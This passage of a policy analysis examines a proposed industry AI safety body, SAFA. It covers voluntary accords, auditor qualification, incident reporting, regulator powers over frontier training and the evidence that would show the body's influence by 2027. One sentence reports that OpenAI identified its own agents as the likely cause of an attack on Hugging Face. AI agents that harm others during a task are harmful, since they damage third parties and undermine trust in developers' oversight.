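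Congress might pass a narrower law more easily. 80,000 Hours sees some sign of support, perhaps enough to override a veto, for requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. If such a law passed, SAFA's guidelines on what to report could matter a good deal, even if the rest of its work remained voluntary.

### Pressure from governments and from the founders themselves

SAFA would begin amid several other promises about AI safety. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

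The accord is voluntary, with no penalties or federal supervision. But it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives opposed the draft order. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they already have another forum for some of SAFA's work.

On 3 December the companies agreed to a set of dates, according to CNA. By 31 December they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

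The accord does not say who is qualified to be an auditor or what an auditor must test, and SAFA plans to address at least the first question. If it opens in early 2027, its founders will already have hired their auditors. SAFA would then have to approve the firms its founders had chosen or tell a founder to find another. Each auditor's first contract will also define what it examines, so several different kinds of audit could be in use within weeks.

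The Paris declaration in November has different supporters. Canada, France and four other countries signed it with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

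One of SAFA's three founders has not signed the declaration, but Cohere, which has criticized the founders, has. Cohere's signature is consistent with its chief executive's claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to having them. SAFA could test that claim by giving Cohere a vote.

According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes world leaders will ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. The principles launched in London on 4 December are voluntary and not meant to shape regulation, so they add little pressure.

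State law has more force. California already holds large frontier developers to their own safety frameworks, and its suit against OpenAI could be expensive. Developers therefore have reason to want a respected standard they can cite in court, though not necessarily a strict one.

Some of the strongest pressure now comes from a founder, Amodei, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out principles for federal legislation. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) summarises them. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they release. Government or licensed auditors would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. A regulator could block a model. Above certain thresholds, it could also stop training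 or release over missing safeguards, even without identifying an immediate danger.

Amodei thinks voluntary promises are not enough because a single company can break them. SAFA would face this free-riding problem without a law. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement the same day. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they called for common standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems do not lose out to faster competitors.

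Anthropic's actions give a rough idea of how much a company will do alone. It said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller experiments, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Under the law Amodei proposes, the wait for substantially more capable models might start at 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The 14-day wait is an experiment, so Anthropic may lengthen it, but the difference is what one would expect if a company could accept a longer delay only when its rivals had to as well.

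### How late the body would be

Judged by the number of safety frameworks already published, SAFA is late, especially for its founders. But some of its planned functions concern practices that are less settled than others.

| Planned function | What the founders already have | Early or late |
|---|---|---|
| Defining existing promises | Their own frameworks, thresholds and baselines | Late |
| Supporting tests before release | Their own tests, and testing agreements with government institutes | Late for methods, earlier for common access rules |
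| Incident reporting | An agreement to share some information through the Forum since March 2025 | Fairly early for common public reports |
| Qualifying auditors | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 under the accord | Early only if SAFA acts almost at once |

SAFA would probably do best to begin with incident reports and auditors. The founders have less existing practice to replace in those areas, and they could adopt common rules without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. A late start hurts the work on auditors most, because even a three-month delay could give each company a working arrangement to defend.

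The table also suggests that SAFA could look successful without changing much, by publishing a report form and a list of approved auditors in its first year while leaving the founders' thresholds as they are. The form and the list would be useful, but they would be poor evidence that a late body can change entrenched practice.

### What to look for by the end of 2027

Any change that the White House accord or state law already requires is weak evidence of SAFA's influence. If all three founders have an external auditor in January, the accord is enough to explain it. Stronger evidence would be a founder replacing its auditor or widening the audit because the first arrangement did not meet SAFA's qualifications.

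SAFA's effect on incident reporting should be easy to check. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 37 days after it had identified its agents as the likely cause. If SAFA set a shorter deadline, outsiders could see whether its members met it. They could also count the incidents that became public only because a member followed the rules. If members reported only what victims or journalists had already revealed, the rules would have changed little.

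The reports that developers publish with new models are another way to judge whether the Authority has changed practice. If it has, then by late 2027 two founders should be reporting results from the same dangerous-capability test, run the same way and compared with the same baseline. At least one of them should also have dropped its old method rather than just adding the common test.

A delayed release would be stronger evidence still, but its absence would be hard to interpret. Suppose the founders submit 12 models in the first year and each independently has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all 12 pass is

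0.9¹² ≈ 28%

A year without a failure would therefore not prove that the tests were too easy. Developers may also fix their models before submitting them. SAFA could show its effect by publishing what each developer changed between the first test and release, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

Membership would show whether the body had become more than an agreement among its founders. Meta's decision on whether to join would be especially informative because Zuckerberg opposed the government's version. If Meta joined after a large customer or an insurer began to require SAFA's checks, that would support the view that outside pressure matters most. If Meta and Cohere joined without such a requirement, and a founder then gave up a threshold that suited it, that would suggest the body itself had more influence.
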